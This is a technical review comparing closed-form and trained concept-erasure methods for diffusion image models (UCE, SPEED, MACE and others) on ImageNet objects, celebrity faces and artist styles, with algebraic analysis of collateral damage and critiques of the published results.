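The main test used ten classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs: cassette player, chain saw, church, gas pump, tench (a fish), garbage truck, English springer (a dog), golf ball, parachute and French horn. Zhang and colleagues erased them one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, with anchors that ChatGPT suggested, such as "stick" for the chain saw and "cucumber" for the tench. A standard classifier then labelled the generated pictures. Only its top prediction counted, and near-synonyms such as "tape player" and "cassette player" were treated as one class.

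Before any edit, the classifier recognised the object in 85.9 percent of the pictures. After erasure, it still recognised the object in 0.8 percent with double projection and 7.8 percent with UCE. Accuracy on the other nine classes fell by 2.4 points with double projection and 6.7 points with UCE. Three slower methods did worse than double projection on both measures. With Erased Stable Diffusion, which retrains the model, the classifier still recognised the object in 7.2 percent of the pictures, and accuracy on the other classes fell by 19.5 points. The corresponding figures were 5.7 percent and 32.5 points for ConceptPrune, which removes neurons, and 9.6 percent and 5.6 points for AGE, which uses adversarial training.

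Golf balls, at 56 percent, and cassette players, at 12 percent, account for most of what UCE failed to erase. The table gives the averages with and without these two objects, for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and for a parallel test on version 1.5.

| Model and classes | Target accuracy left, UCE | Target accuracy left, double projection | Loss on other classes, UCE | Loss on other classes, double projection |
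|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4, all ten | 7.8% | 0.8% | 6.7 points | 2.4 points |
| SD 1.4, without the two | 1.3% | 0.8% | 5.0 points | 1.9 points |
| SD 1.5, all ten | 10.5% | 0.7% | 5.1 points | 1.8 points |
| SD 1.5, without the two | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.9 points | 1.1 points |

Without the two problem cases, both methods erase the target object almost completely, and UCE is slightly ahead on version 1.5, so the null-space constraint does little for erasure itself. It benefits the other classes, where it cuts the loss by a little over 60 percent in every row.

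Small differences for single classes mean little here. Zhang and colleagues give no standard deviations for UCE and double projection because both edits are deterministic, but image generation still starts from random noise. After some edits, accuracy on the other classes even rose by as much as 1.9 points.

### Why golf balls survive

The model still generates many golf balls after a UCE edit because UCE's code edits only the last token of a name. In CLIP's text encoder, each token's embedding draws on earlier tokens but not later ones. Redirecting "ball" therefore removes the information about golf that its embedding carried, but the embedding of "golf" still produces much the same key and value in the cross-attention layers.

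Seven of the ten class names have two words, and in Stable Diffusion 1.4 the shortcut fails badly on only two of them, "golf ball" and "cassette player". Changing "English springer" to "English cat" removes the dog because the second word carries most of the visual meaning, whereas in the two failed cases the first word does. The shortcut therefore fails because the edit covers only one of the target's several embeddings, not because a linear map can't separate golf balls from other things.

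Zhang and colleagues checked this by making UCE redirect every token of the name. Their appendix reports that this improved the golf-ball result from 12.0 to 2.0 percent and reduced the loss on other classes from 20.8 to 16.2 points. The starting figures don't match the golf-ball row of their main results, which has 56.0 percent and 6.2 points. They exactly match the cassette-player row, as does the 3.3-point loss the appendix gives for double projection, so the appendix almost certainly mislabels the object. If so, redirecting every token makes UCE as good as double projection at erasing cassette players, at 2.0 percent each, but its loss on other classes is still about five times as large. It also means the paper has no corrected figure for golf balls.

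Redirecting every token can also affect other concepts that share a word with the target. An edit that changes "golf" may also change golf courses and golf clubs. The test cannot detect this because no two of the ten class names share a word.

### Why exact protection leaks

Zhang and colleagues blame position and context for the 2.4 points that double projection still costs the other classes. The algebra shows how large this effect can be. Write the retained embedding as $p$ and the embedding that actually occurs in the prompt as $p+d$. Since $\Delta p=0$, the output changes by

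$$\Delta(p+d)=\Delta d=\frac{x^\top U^\top d}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,b ,$$

where $b$ is the full output change of the target and $x$ is the part of the target outside the retained span. The retained concept therefore moves along the same line as the target, by at most $\lVert U^\top d\rVert/\lVert x\rVert$ times as much.

In the two-dimensional example, $\lVert x\rVert$ was 0.6. If a prompt adds 0.1 to the protected concept's second coordinate, the edit moves that concept a sixth as far as the target. If the target's outside part were only 0.1 long, the same deviation would move the protected concept as far as the target. Linear overlap therefore amplifies the damage from variation with context, even when the target is far enough outside the span for the edit to erase it perfectly.

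Zhang and colleagues write that it is generally infeasible to make the update zero on every positional vector as well. Under their simplified model, which adds a positional vector to the content vector, it would be feasible. Stable Diffusion 1.4 accepts prompts of up to 77 tokens, so the positional vectors span at most 77 of the 768 dimensions. Adding them to the retained set would make the protection exact.

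Self-attention is harder to handle because it leaves no fixed set of positional vectors to protect. An engineer can still sample a word in many prompts and protect all the results, but each independent sample uses up a dimension. The size of $U^\top d$ relative to $x$ would be worth measuring first, which requires only the text encoder. Zhang and colleagues do not report that measurement, and in their appendix on leakage they argue from the model's structure.

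### Editing before position and context

Their experiment on FLUX gives some indirect evidence. There they edited the embedding layer, before position and context come in. Double projection left a mean accuracy of 1.0 percent on the target, against 23.9 percent for UCE, and cost the other classes 0.6 points, against 2.2 for UCE. (The ten results for double projection actually average 1.3 percent; the paper prints 1.0.)

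The paper's text misstates this comparison. It gives 23.9 percent as UCE's loss on other classes, which would make double projection's loss about forty times smaller. The results table shows that 23.9 percent is the accuracy left on the target, and UCE's actual loss on other classes is a little under four times that of double projection.

Double projection lost less on FLUX than on Stable Diffusion 1.4, as the explanation from position and context predicts. But the comparison changes both the model and the layer, and UCE's loss also fell, from 6.7 to 2.2 points, although UCE has no exact guarantee at either layer. Much of the improvement may therefore be unrelated to exactness. Editing both layers of the same model would show whether it is.

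Protection was not exact on FLUX either. Zhang and colleagues compared pictures of retained concepts before and after the edit using LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference that would have been zero if the edit had preserved every token in the prompt. The average was 0.058 for double projection and 0.118 for UCE. Possible causes of the difference between the pictures include numerical rounding and ordinary words in the prompt that were not on the retained list. Double projection also had a lower average FID, a distance between two sets of images, at 8.7 against 14.1 for UCE. It had the lower FID for every one of the ten concepts except the tench.

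UCE's weak erasure on FLUX needs a separate explanation, as it left 76 percent for golf balls, 73 for gas pumps and 63 for churches. Double projection is also linear and left 1, 0 and 12 percent for the same objects, so nonlinear structure cannot have prevented a linear edit from working. This counts against explaining UCE's results by Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that direct linear projections may not fully capture the model's geometry. Last-token editing may explain the results for golf balls and gas pumps, but not for "church", which is one word. Another possible explanation, which nobody has tested here, is UCE's identity term, which resists changes to the target's embedding and has more influence when embeddings have small norms.

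### A near neighbour that did not suffer

The two-dimensional example suggests that an unlisted neighbour of the target is at particular risk. Zhang and colleagues tested for such damage on seven other ImageNet classes after erasing "cassette player" from FLUX. They chose "loudspeaker" as one of the seven because it is also audio equipment. The classifier's accuracy on loudspeakers rose from 93 percent to 96 percent with double projection and to 95 percent with UCE.

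The average loss over all seven classes was 0.4 points with double projection and 4.4 with UCE. The largest losses under UCE were 13 points for volleyballs and 6 for African elephants, neither of which is obviously related to cassette players. Zhang and colleagues justify short retained lists by citing earlier work on AGE, which found that erasure mainly harms concepts related to the target. In this experiment the harm did not follow relatedness, although the volleyball result is noisy because the model generated volleyballs poorly to begin with (39 percent).

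The paper is inconsistent about whether the edit protected loudspeakers. Its main text presents the experiment as a test beyond the retained set, but the appendix states that the retained matrix now contains a near neighbour of the erased concept. If that set included "loudspeaker", its survival is the expected effect of the constraint. Otherwise, the result is evidence that a concept close in meaning to the erased one can survive without protection.

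The example in the plane and the loudspeaker test involve different kinds of similarity. In the plane, the two embeddings pointed in similar directions. "Loudspeaker" and "cassette player" are related in meaning but share no words, and at FLUX's embedding layer the encoder has not yet used any context that might bring their vectors closer. "Record player" would be a harder test at that layer because it shares a token with "cassette player". The loudspeaker test would also be harder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the edit acts on embeddings that already include context.

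### Do the edits hold in larger models?

Closed-form edits became popular on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are small by current standards. *Empty SPACE* reports that these edits lose much of their effect on Stable Diffusion XL, whose key and value matrices have 340 million parameters, compared with 19 million in the earlier models. The evidence comes mainly from artistic styles and nudity. Pictures requested in the style of Van Gogh were evaluated by CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a text. They scored 33.81 on the unedited model. UCE lowered the score only to 33.56, and the null-space edit of Li and colleagues to 33.49.

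The paper's remedy, SPACE, adds to UCE's objective a penalty on the absolute size of every weight,

$$\mathcal{L}(W')+\mu\sum_{i,j}\lvert W'_{ij}\rvert ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is UCE's objective, including its identity term, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. This has no one-step solution. The method repeatedly takes a step that lowers $\mathcal{L}$ and then moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, so that small weights become exactly zero. A thousand repetitions take under two minutes and leave 80 to 90 percent of the cross-attention weights at zero.

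SPACE lowered Van Gogh's score to 30.00, but it lowered Picasso's more, from 34.06 to 27.85, even though Picasso was supposed to be retained. When SPACE erased Monet along with Van Gogh, Picasso's score fell only to 30.90. Some collateral change is hard to avoid because the penalty applies to the weights themselves, not to the change in them. Setting most of a matrix to zero alters its output for nearly every embedding, whereas a null-space edit preserves the output for every embedding in the retained span.

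Two control experiments support the claim that sparsity is what erases the style. Without the sparsity penalty, the same procedure produced images much like UCE's. Giving more weight to the erasure term in UCE degraded the images without removing the style cleanly. It remains unclear how much of SPACE's effect is specific to Van Gogh and how much is a general weakening of the text's influence on style.

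*Empty SPACE* attributes the failure of ordinary edits to the number of parameters, because a large model spreads information about a concept across them. The algebra does not directly support this, since a null-space update sends the target embedding to the anchor's output however many rows $W$ has, provided the target lies outside the retained span and nothing penalises the size of the update. If the style persists after such an edit, the information must be in embeddings that the edit did not cover, or must reach the image network by another route. Stable Diffusion XL has such a route because it also feeds a single vector summarising the whole prompt into the network, outside the cross-attention layers.

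Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, found that a similar route matters in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. In both models, a summary vector passes through its own small network, which they also had to edit to suppress concepts effectively.

Model size may be less of a problem when erasing objects. *Empty SPACE* notes that sparsity is not strictly necessary for erasing objects or celebrities, and suggests that they are easier to erase than styles because they occupy only part of the picture, while a style covers all of it. It supports this with a handful of pictures of celebrities from Juggernaut-XL, a model derived from Stable Diffusion XL, but gives no measurements on objects.

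Kumar and colleagues tested UCE on objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and two sizes of Infinity, a model that builds an image piece by piece from coarse to fine. They erased objects from a set of 20, with the empty prompt as the anchor, and had a vision-language model label the results. They compared UCE with their own method, BLOCK, which replaces the layer that carries text into the image network. In the replacement network, each token activates only 32 of many thousands of features. To erase a concept, BLOCK takes the features activated by the concept's tokens and redirects them to the output for an empty token. Choosing which features to activate is nonlinear, so BLOCK is not a linear edit.

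| Model | Target accuracy left, UCE | Target accuracy left, BLOCK | Accuracy on objects, unedited | Accuracy on other objects, UCE | Accuracy on other objects, BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 15.6% | 32.0% | 94.3% | 82.2% | 93.0% |
| FLUX | 12.6% | 6.8% | 95.3% | 82.3% | 96.6% |
| Infinity-2B | 27.5% | 8.8% | 95.6% | 69.3% | 84.5% |
| Infinity-8B | 24.7% | 9.8% | 96.4% | 69.4% | 95.7% |

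UCE still erases most of the target on these models, but scores for the other objects fall by 12 to 27 points. The corresponding drop on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 6.7 points, but that test used different objects, anchors and classifiers, so the comparison shows only the rough direction of the difference. BLOCK preserves the other objects better than UCE on all four models, but on Stable Diffusion 3.5 it leaves about twice as much of the target. BLOCK also needs up to 100 minutes of training per model before it can erase anything, after which each concept takes about a second.

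Sheer size does not explain UCE's losses. Infinity-8B has four times as many parameters as Infinity-2B, and UCE performs almost identically on the two.

The way newer models handle text may also contribute to the differences in this table, but it cannot be the main cause. Stable Diffusion 1.4 computes the text embeddings once and gives the same vectors to every cross-attention layer, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX update them at every layer, together with the image. In those two models, a constraint based on the encoder's output describes at best the input of the first layer, and the leakage from context should grow with depth. This is a good reason to doubt any exact guarantee on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. However, if the changing embeddings were the main cause, UCE should do better on Infinity, which keeps its text embeddings fixed. For objects, it does worse at both erasing and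 preserving.

UCE also deteriorated when Kumar and colleagues removed objects one after another. On FLUX, its combined score for erasure and preservation had dropped by roughly 15 to 20 points by the tenth object. Each edit starts from the already edited weights, so errors on the retained concepts add up. Kumar and colleagues did not test a null-space edit, which should avoid this buildup. If every update is zero on the same retained span, their sum is also zero there, so the listed embeddings accumulate no error however many objects the engineer removes.

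## Erasing ten, fifty and a hundred celebrities

A closed-form edit rarely has trouble with one target, but a hundred targets of the same kind are harder because their embeddings overlap and the edit usually maps them all to one anchor. The standard test is to erase celebrities, using a benchmark introduced in *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Li and colleagues later evaluated their null-space edit, SPEED, and four other methods on it.

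### Two hundred names and a face detector

Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws well enough for the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a face-recognition program, to identify. They put 100 in an erasure group and 100 in a retention group. A good edit makes the detector fail on the first group and leaves its accuracy on the second unchanged.

Li and colleagues erased the first 10, the first 50 and then all 100 names of the erasure group, with "person" as the anchor each time. They used five prompts, including "a portrait of" the celebrity and a picture of the celebrity at a public event. Each edited model generated 500 pictures of retained celebrities, five per person, and 500 of erased ones. They also generated pictures from 1,000 captions in MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and measured the FID between the edited and unedited models' pictures.

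Each cell of the table gives the results for 10, 50 and 100 erased names. RECE is another closed-form method, and Concept Ablation retrains part of the model.

| Method | Retained celebrities recognised (%) | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | FID on captions | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.7 | 92.0 / 93.1 / 90.2 | – | – |
| Concept Ablation | 77.9 / 75.4 / 58.8 | 60.8 / 64.0 / 42.9 | 42 / 255 / 235 | 900 / 4,500 / 9,000 |
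| UCE | 71.2 / 31.9 / 20.9 | 0.2 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 84 / 210 / 185 | 1.5 / 1.8 / 2.1 |
| RECE | 67.4 / 19.8 / 23.7 | 0.3 / 1.0 / 2.4 | 171 / 213 / 178 | 2.5 / 6.3 / 11.0 |
| MACE | 87.7 / 84.3 / 80.2 | 1.6 / 3.4 / 4.8 | 37 / 45 / 50 | 207 / 936 / 1,736 |
| SPEED | 89.1 / 88.5 / 85.5 | 1.8 / 3.5 / 5.9 | 30 / 39 / 45 | 3.8 / 4.2 / 5.0 |

UCE erases every name but badly damages the model. After 100 erasures, the detector recognises only a fifth of the retained celebrities, and images generated from ordinary captions bear little relation to them, with the CLIP score falling from 26.5 to 13.5. UCE's perfect erasure score means little because any model that cannot generate recognisable faces would also get it. The small recovery in FID between 50 and 100 names does not suggest that the model improved, since it is broken at both points.

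SPEED preserves the most retained celebrities at every size, and MACE comes second. The gap between them is 1.4 points at 10 names, 4.2 at 50 and 5.3 at 100. Each figure is based on 500 pictures, so chance alone could produce a difference of about four points, and only the gap at 100 names is reasonably clear. SPEED's advantage in speed is much clearer, since it erases 100 names in 5 seconds while MACE takes 29 minutes.

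The recognition figures may understate the damage done by the most destructive methods. A share of 500 pictures should be a multiple of 0.2 percent, but most of the published values are not, which suggests that the detector scored only pictures in which it found a face. Concept Ablation's two figures for 100 names, 58.82 and 42.86 percent, equal 10/17 and 3/7, which would fit a very small number of scored pictures. Lu and colleagues separately measure the proportion of pictures that show a face. Li and colleagues' results table does not include this measure, so UCE's true loss may be larger than 69 points.

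### How MACE keeps the other faces

MACE also uses least squares, which makes its success informative. It starts from the observation that the text encoder spreads a name's meaning over the rest of the prompt. Lu and colleagues showed this by replacing the embedding of "puppy" in a prompt with that of the end-of-text token, after which the model still drew a puppy.

MACE has three stages. It first uses a least-squares edit to change the keys and values of the words around the name to what they would be if a generic word replaced the name, leaving the name's own keys and values unchanged. It then trains a small LoRA module for each celebrity, using eight generated pictures and 50 steps, to stop the name's tokens from drawing attention to the part of the picture that shows the person. A LoRA is a product of two thin matrices that is added to a weight matrix. Finally, MACE solves a second least-squares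 problem to merge all the modules into one matrix, which should reproduce each module's output for its own target and the original model's output for the protected embeddings.

Training concentrates on the later denoising steps. A portrait of any "Bill" is only a vague face in the early steps, and the identity emerges later. Intervening late can therefore remove Bill Clinton and keep Bill Murray, who is in the retention group.

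Lu and colleagues tested these parts on all 100 names. The first stage alone left 67.8 percent of the celebrities targeted for erasure recognisable, so most of a name's information is still in the name's own tokens. Adding the modules and merging them by a weighted average, without the focus on late steps, erased nearly all the targeted celebrities but cut recognition of retained celebrities to 32.2 percent. Merging by least squares instead raised that to 61.8 percent, and adding the focus on late steps raised it to 84.6 percent.

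That last figure is 4.4 points higher than the one Li and colleagues obtained for MACE. The unedited model also scored higher in Lu and colleagues' test, at 93.9 percent against 89.7. MACE therefore lowered the score by nearly the same amount both times, 9.3 points in its inventors' test and 9.5 in the rerun.

Another experiment by Lu and colleagues bears on SPEED's decision to edit only the value matrices. When they trained only the values for the usual 50 steps, recognition of retained celebrities fell to 38.7 percent, compared with 80.5 percent when they trained only the keys. But the values-only version also erased far more, and when stopped after five steps, it matched the keys-only version on both erasure and retention. Training the values takes effect faster, so the experiment is not evidence that editing them is inherently more harmful.

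Since MACE ends with a least-squares edit much like UCE's, least squares alone cannot explain UCE's collapse. MACE's edits differ in what they protect and how strongly. By default, the protected embeddings include MS-COCO captions as well as material from the target's own domain, so the caption test partly covers material that MACE protects. The objective also multiplies the preservation term by an adjustable weight, which Li and colleagues set to 120,000 for 50 names. As that weight grows without limit, a least-squares edit with a penalty on the size of the update approaches a null-space edit with the same penalty, but UCE operates far from that limit.

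### Why the damage adds up

For $T$ targets, the least-squares update moves a retained embedding $r$ by

$$\Delta r=\sum_{i=1}^{T} g_i\,b_i,\qquad g_i=c_i^\top N^{-1}r,\qquad N=\sum_i c_ic_i^\top+\sum_j r_jr_j^\top+\lambda I,$$

where $b_i=W(a_i-c_i)$ is the output change that erasing target $i$ calls for. Every target contributes a term. The terms accumulate if the $g_i$ have the same sign and the $b_i$ point in similar directions, which is likely when every target is a person's name and every anchor is "person".

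However, the sum can also be exactly zero. Suppose λ=0 and the target and retained embeddings are all linearly independent. A linear map can send independent vectors anywhere, so some matrix takes every target to its anchor's output and leaves every retained output unchanged. That matrix makes both sums in the objective zero, and least squares will find it or another that does the same. The embeddings of two hundred names in 768 dimensions are normally independent. Damage to the listed embeddings themselves therefore requires either regularisation (here, the identity term) or linear dependence.

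An idealised case shows how regularisation does it. Let every embedding have length 1, and let any two of them, target or retained, have the same cosine $\rho$. There are $m$ retained concepts, and every target calls for the same output change $b$. The update then has the form $\Delta=bu^\top$, where $u$ minimises

$$\sum_i(u\cdot c_i-1)^2+\sum_j(u\cdot r_j)^2+\lambda\lVert u\rVert^2 .$$

Write $t$ for $u\cdot c_i$ and $f$ for $u\cdot r_j$, the fractions of $b$ by which a target and a retained concept move. Setting the derivative to zero shows that $u$ is a sum of the embeddings, in which each target has the coefficient $\alpha=(1-t)/\lambda$ and each retained concept the coefficient $\beta=-f/\lambda$. With $S=T\alpha+m\beta$ for the total of the coefficients, the equal cosines give $t=(1-\rho)\alpha+\rho S$ and $f=(1-\rho)\beta+\rho S$. Solving these equations yields

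$$S=\frac{T}{1-\rho+\lambda+\rho(m+T)},\qquad f=\frac{\lambda}{1-\rho+\lambda}\,\rho S .$$

A concept that is on neither list but has the same cosine with all the others moves by $\rho S$. The table gives the results for $\rho=0.8$, $\lambda=0.5$ and 100 retained concepts, as percentages of $b$. The last two columns show the results for a null-space edit with the same penalty. This edit does not move the retained concepts.

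| Targets | Target, least squares | Retained, least squares | Unlisted, least squares | Target, null space | Unlisted, null space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 0.7% | 1% | 29% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 35% | 6% | 9% | 31% | 3% |
| 50 | 52% | 24% | 33% | 37% | 12% |
| 100 | 64% | 36% | 50% | 44% | 22% |

Each target adds less than one percent to a retained concept's movement, but a hundred of them add up to more than a third. This happens because the identity term imposes a large penalty when $u$ separates vectors that are close together. Moving the whole neighbourhood carries a smaller penalty, and this advantage grows with the number of targets.

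The numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for Stable Diffusion. The influence of the $\lambda$ term depends on the size of $\lambda$ relative to the squared length of the embeddings, so making all embeddings ten times longer reduces it a hundredfold. Listed concepts then barely move, but unlisted ones still do. With $\lambda=0$ and 100 targets, unlisted concepts move by 50 percent under either kind of edit, which is the same as before for least squares and more than twice as much for the null-space edit. The movement of unlisted concepts may matter more in practice, because a retained name in a real prompt never has exactly the embedding that the engineer listed, and the prompt's other tokens may not be on the list. The start token is a particular risk under UCE unless the engineer lists it, whereas SPEED holds its output fixed.

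Assuming a single output change $b$ also overstates the damage. If "person" has a cosine of 0.8 with every name and $W$ preserves angles, any two of the required changes have a cosine of 0.5. A hundred of them then add up to 71 times the length of one, and the retained concept moves by 25 percent instead of 36 percent. If the changes were perpendicular, they would add up to only ten times the length of one, and the retained concept would move by 3.6 percent. By this reasoning, a shared anchor makes mass erasure more damaging. Repeating the celebrity test with varied anchors would test this, although it might be hard to find a hundred harmless anchors whose output changes point in different directions.

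### Two published claims about the damage

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues compares how far a retained concept moves with how far a single target moves. In the example, with the identity term included in $N$, a single target gives a ratio of 0.7 to 29, or about 2.4 percent, although the two embeddings have a cosine of 0.8. The ratio is much lower than the cosine because $N^{-1}$ discounts the directions that many concepts on the retained list share. The theorem is correct, but an engineer cannot apply it by looking at cosines between embeddings.

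The theorem also does not account for accumulation. With 100 targets, the same ratio is 36 to 64, or 55 percent, and that increase comes from summing the $g_ib_i$. To cover mass erasure, the theorem would need a condition on the sum, including the directions of the output changes.

The positive lower bound that Li and colleagues claim for UCE's damage fails when target and retained embeddings are orthogonal. This matches the formula for $f$, which gives zero whenever $\rho=0$, for any number of targets. Their proof factors the damage into a product of matrices, one of which is $(A-C)C^\top$, where the columns of $C$ are the targets and the columns of $A$ are their anchors. It then bounds the product from below using that matrix's smallest nonzero singular value, which is valid only for vectors with no component along the directions whose singular value is zero. With 100 targets the matrix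 has rank at most 100, so at least 668 of the 768 directions have singular value zero, and no assumption ensures that the relevant vectors have no component along them.

Even a valid bound of this form would not prove that damage grows as targets are added, because its denominator contains the squared norm of $N$, which also tends to increase with more targets. The experiments leave little doubt that UCE's damage grows, but the published proof does not show this.

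### The length of the protected list

In the formula for unlisted concepts, $\rho S$ is close to $T/(m+T)$, the targets' share of the combined list, when $\rho$ is high and the lists are long. Damage to ordinary pictures should then depend less on how many concepts are erased than on how many others are protected at the same time. This prediction can be tested against published data.

Gandikota and colleagues ran the largest scaling test of UCE. They took 1,000 artists, erased between 1 and 1,000 of them, and protected the rest. Lu and colleagues erased 100 artists with UCE and used another 100 as a retention group, which UCE presumably protected. Both teams measured the results on 30,000 MS-COCO captions, and their unedited models performed almost the same, with a CLIP score of 31.3 and an FID between 14 and 14.5.

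| Test of UCE | Erased | Protected | Targets' share | CLIP score on captions | FID on captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | 10 | 990 | 1% | 31.5 | 15.6 |
| Gandikota and colleagues | 100 | 900 | 10% | 30.1 | 15.1 |
| Gandikota and colleagues | 500 | 500 | 50% | 21.1 | 72.4 |
| Lu and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 50% | 19.2 | 77.7 |
| Gandikota and colleagues | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 16.8 | 85.5 |

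The two tests with a 50 percent share of targets did almost the same damage, although one erased five times as many artists as the other. Outcomes differed greatly between the two tests that erased 100 artists. The damage therefore depended much more on the share of targets than on their number, and Gandikota and colleagues' summary that UCE can erase up to 100 artists before image quality suffers holds only for a long protected list. The share cannot predict the damage exactly, because a thousand equally spaced vectors do not fit into 768 dimensions and the lists contained different artists.

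The results also show that average scores change later than individual pictures do. LPIPS, which compares individual pictures before and after the edit, rose from 0.05 for one erased artist to 0.13 for ten and 0.30 for a hundred, while CLIP score and FID hardly changed. The model was already drawing different pictures for the same captions, but they were just as good on average.

The evidence for celebrities is less consistent. Lu and colleagues found that UCE's scores on captions left the acceptable range only when they erased more than 10 names while protecting 100, which agrees with the pattern for artists. But in Li and colleagues' rerun, erasing 10 names lowered the CLIP score on captions from 26.5 to 24.1 and recognition of retained celebrities by 18 points. If UCE protected the whole retention group, the targets made up 9 percent of the names in the edit. Celebrity names may overlap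 more than artists' names do, and they all share one anchor, but differences in settings between the two laboratories could equally explain the discrepancy.

Protecting 100 independent names leaves 668 dimensions for a null-space edit, so an engineer can choose anchors freely for at most 668 targets. Erasing a thousand names exactly is therefore impossible in general, however fast the method is. Li and colleagues stopped at 100 names, and Lu and colleagues warned that MACE might not scale to thousands because its performance declined between 10 and 100.

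### Protecting the word "person"

Redirecting many celebrities to "person" can also harm "person" itself. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026), Tu, Li and colleagues show images of "person" deteriorating as the number of erased celebrities rises from 10 to 30 to 50. They attribute this to visual features that the celebrities share with people in general. For closed-form edits, the algebra suggests a more direct cause: "person" lies close to every target and isn't on the protected list.

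SuPLoRA groups targets under a broader concept that a language model chooses, such as "person" or "bird", and trains one LoRA module for each group. Each module adds $AB$ to the weights, where $B$ is applied to the input first and $A$ maps the result to the output. SuPLoRA fixes $B$ so that its rows are orthogonal to the main directions in a set of descriptions of the broader concept, and trains only $A$. For any embedding $h$ in the span of those directions, $Bh=0$, so the module doesn't change the layer's output. For the "person" group, this is a null-space constraint with "person" as the retained concept. The last stage merges the modules with a least-squares step like MACE's, after which the constraint may no longer hold exactly.

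Tu and colleagues erased 64 concepts together: 30 celebrities, 30 objects and 4 pornographic terms. The detector recognised 83.4 percent of retained celebrities with SuPLoRA, 78.5 percent with MACE and 73.6 percent with UCE. In their ablation, it recognised 79.1 percent with an ordinary LoRA, 81.1 percent with a fixed random $B$ and 83.4 percent with the orthogonal $B$. On the CLIP score for the broader concepts, the random $B$ achieved nearly nine-tenths of the orthogonal $B$'s improvement over the ordinary LoRA. A few random directions in 768 dimensions are almost orthogonal to any small set of descriptions, so choosing them carefully can help only a little.

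UCE's result here looks inconsistent with its collapse in Li and colleagues' test, where erasing 50 names reduced recognition to 31.9 percent. Tu and colleagues also found UCE about as good as MACE on captions. The difference between the two tests could come from the mixture of domains, which gives the targets different anchors and less overlap, which would be consistent with the example. But Tu and colleagues list a run time of 218 minutes for UCE, while Li and colleagues ran it in two seconds. Either the timing includes something else or the two groups ran UCE differently. Until that is clear, the 73.6 percent is weak evidence that UCE can handle 64 concepts.

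### What the retained score measures

In *SPEED*, Li and colleagues state that they used the entire retention group as the retained set in every run. They therefore score preservation on the same 100 celebrities that the edit is meant to protect. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), which describes a test with 50 of the benchmark's celebrities as targets, also builds its retained set from the 100 to be preserved, together with 1,000 captions. The benchmark measures how well a method preserves the celebrities it is explicitly given to protect. It includes no celebrities outside the target and retention groups, so it cannot measure what happens to everyone else the model can draw.

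That should be easy for a null-space edit, yet SPEED's score falls by 4.1 points when it erases 100 names. A lack of free dimensions cannot be the cause. The 100 retained names fill at most 100 dimensions, and the perturbed copies that SPEED adds lie along a single further direction. Even with the start token and the empty prompt fixed, hundreds of dimensions are left for the 100 targets. The cut-off for weak directions is also unlikely to be the cause. At the value of 0.0001 that Li and colleagues use for mass erasure, no retained embedding has a component longer than 0.01 along an ignored direction, so only a very large update could do visible harm there.

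One plausible explanation is the filter that removes less affected concepts from the retained set before the edit. The benchmark still scores the celebrities that the filter removes, but the constraint no longer covers them. In the idealised example, a null-space edit moved unlisted concepts by 3, 12 and 22 percent for 10, 50 and 100 targets. SPEED's losses also increase with the number of names, from 0.6 to 1.2 to 4.1 points, although the first two are too small to distinguish from chance.

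The other possible cause is variation with context, because the constraint covers only one combined vector per name. Any part of a token's embedding outside the protected span picks up a contribution from every target, so this leak also grows with the number of edits. Rerunning the test without the filter would help separate the two explanations. Protecting only 100 names leaves enough dimensions even without the filter, so if the 4.1 points remained, context would be the likelier cause. Leaving half of the retention group off the protected list in the same experiment would add the group of unlisted celebrities that the benchmark lacks.

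## Erasing an artist's style

An artist's style is harder to locate in a picture than a celebrity's face, which occupies one area and can be checked for with a detector. Asking for Van Gogh changes the colours, the brushstrokes and the way outlines bend, and often adds his subjects, such as cypresses and wheat fields. Other painters share most of these traits. Monet also built pictures from short strokes of broken colour, and Gauguin also used strong, unnatural colour. Erasing Van Gogh's style therefore means removing a combination of mostly shared traits, and it is unclear how much must be removed for the erasure to count as complete.

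### Redirecting Van Gogh to "art"

Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, with "art" as the anchor. They used 30 prompt templates written by ChatGPT, such as one for a landscape of rolling hills with dramatic brushwork in the artist's style. Each edited model generated 300 images per artist. The CLIP score measured how much of the target style remained, and FID measured how much images in other artists' styles differed from the unedited model's. The table shows the results for Van Gogh, with the average of the four FID values in the last column.

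| Method | CLIP score, Van Gogh | FID, Picasso | FID, Monet | FID, Gauguin | FID, Caravaggio | Mean FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 28.75 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Concept Ablation | 28.16 | 77.0 | 63.8 | 63.2 | 79.3 | 70.8 |
| MACE | 26.66 | 69.9 | 60.9 | 56.2 | 69.0 | 64.0 |
| RECE | 26.39 | 60.6 | 61.1 | 47.1 | 72.9 | 60.4 |
| UCE | 28.10 | 43.0 | 40.5 | 32.6 | 61.7 | 44.5 |
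| SPEED | 26.29 | 35.9 | 16.9 | 24.9 | 39.8 | 29.4 |

When Van Gogh was the target, SPEED lowered his score the most and disturbed the other four artists the least. But UCE kept Monet closer to the original than SPEED did when Picasso was the target (FID of 16.7 against 19.9), and kept Picasso closer when Monet was the target (38.7 against 41.2), so the paper's claim that SPEED has the lowest FID for every non-target concept is not quite right.

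Caravaggio, who painted dark religious scenes around 1600, has the highest FID under four of the five methods, while Gauguin, who worked alongside Van Gogh, has the lowest under four. The damage therefore does not track how close an artist was to Van Gogh historically. This pattern may reflect FID more than the edits, since FID also depends on how varied an artist's pictures are, so comparisons within a column are safer than those across a row.

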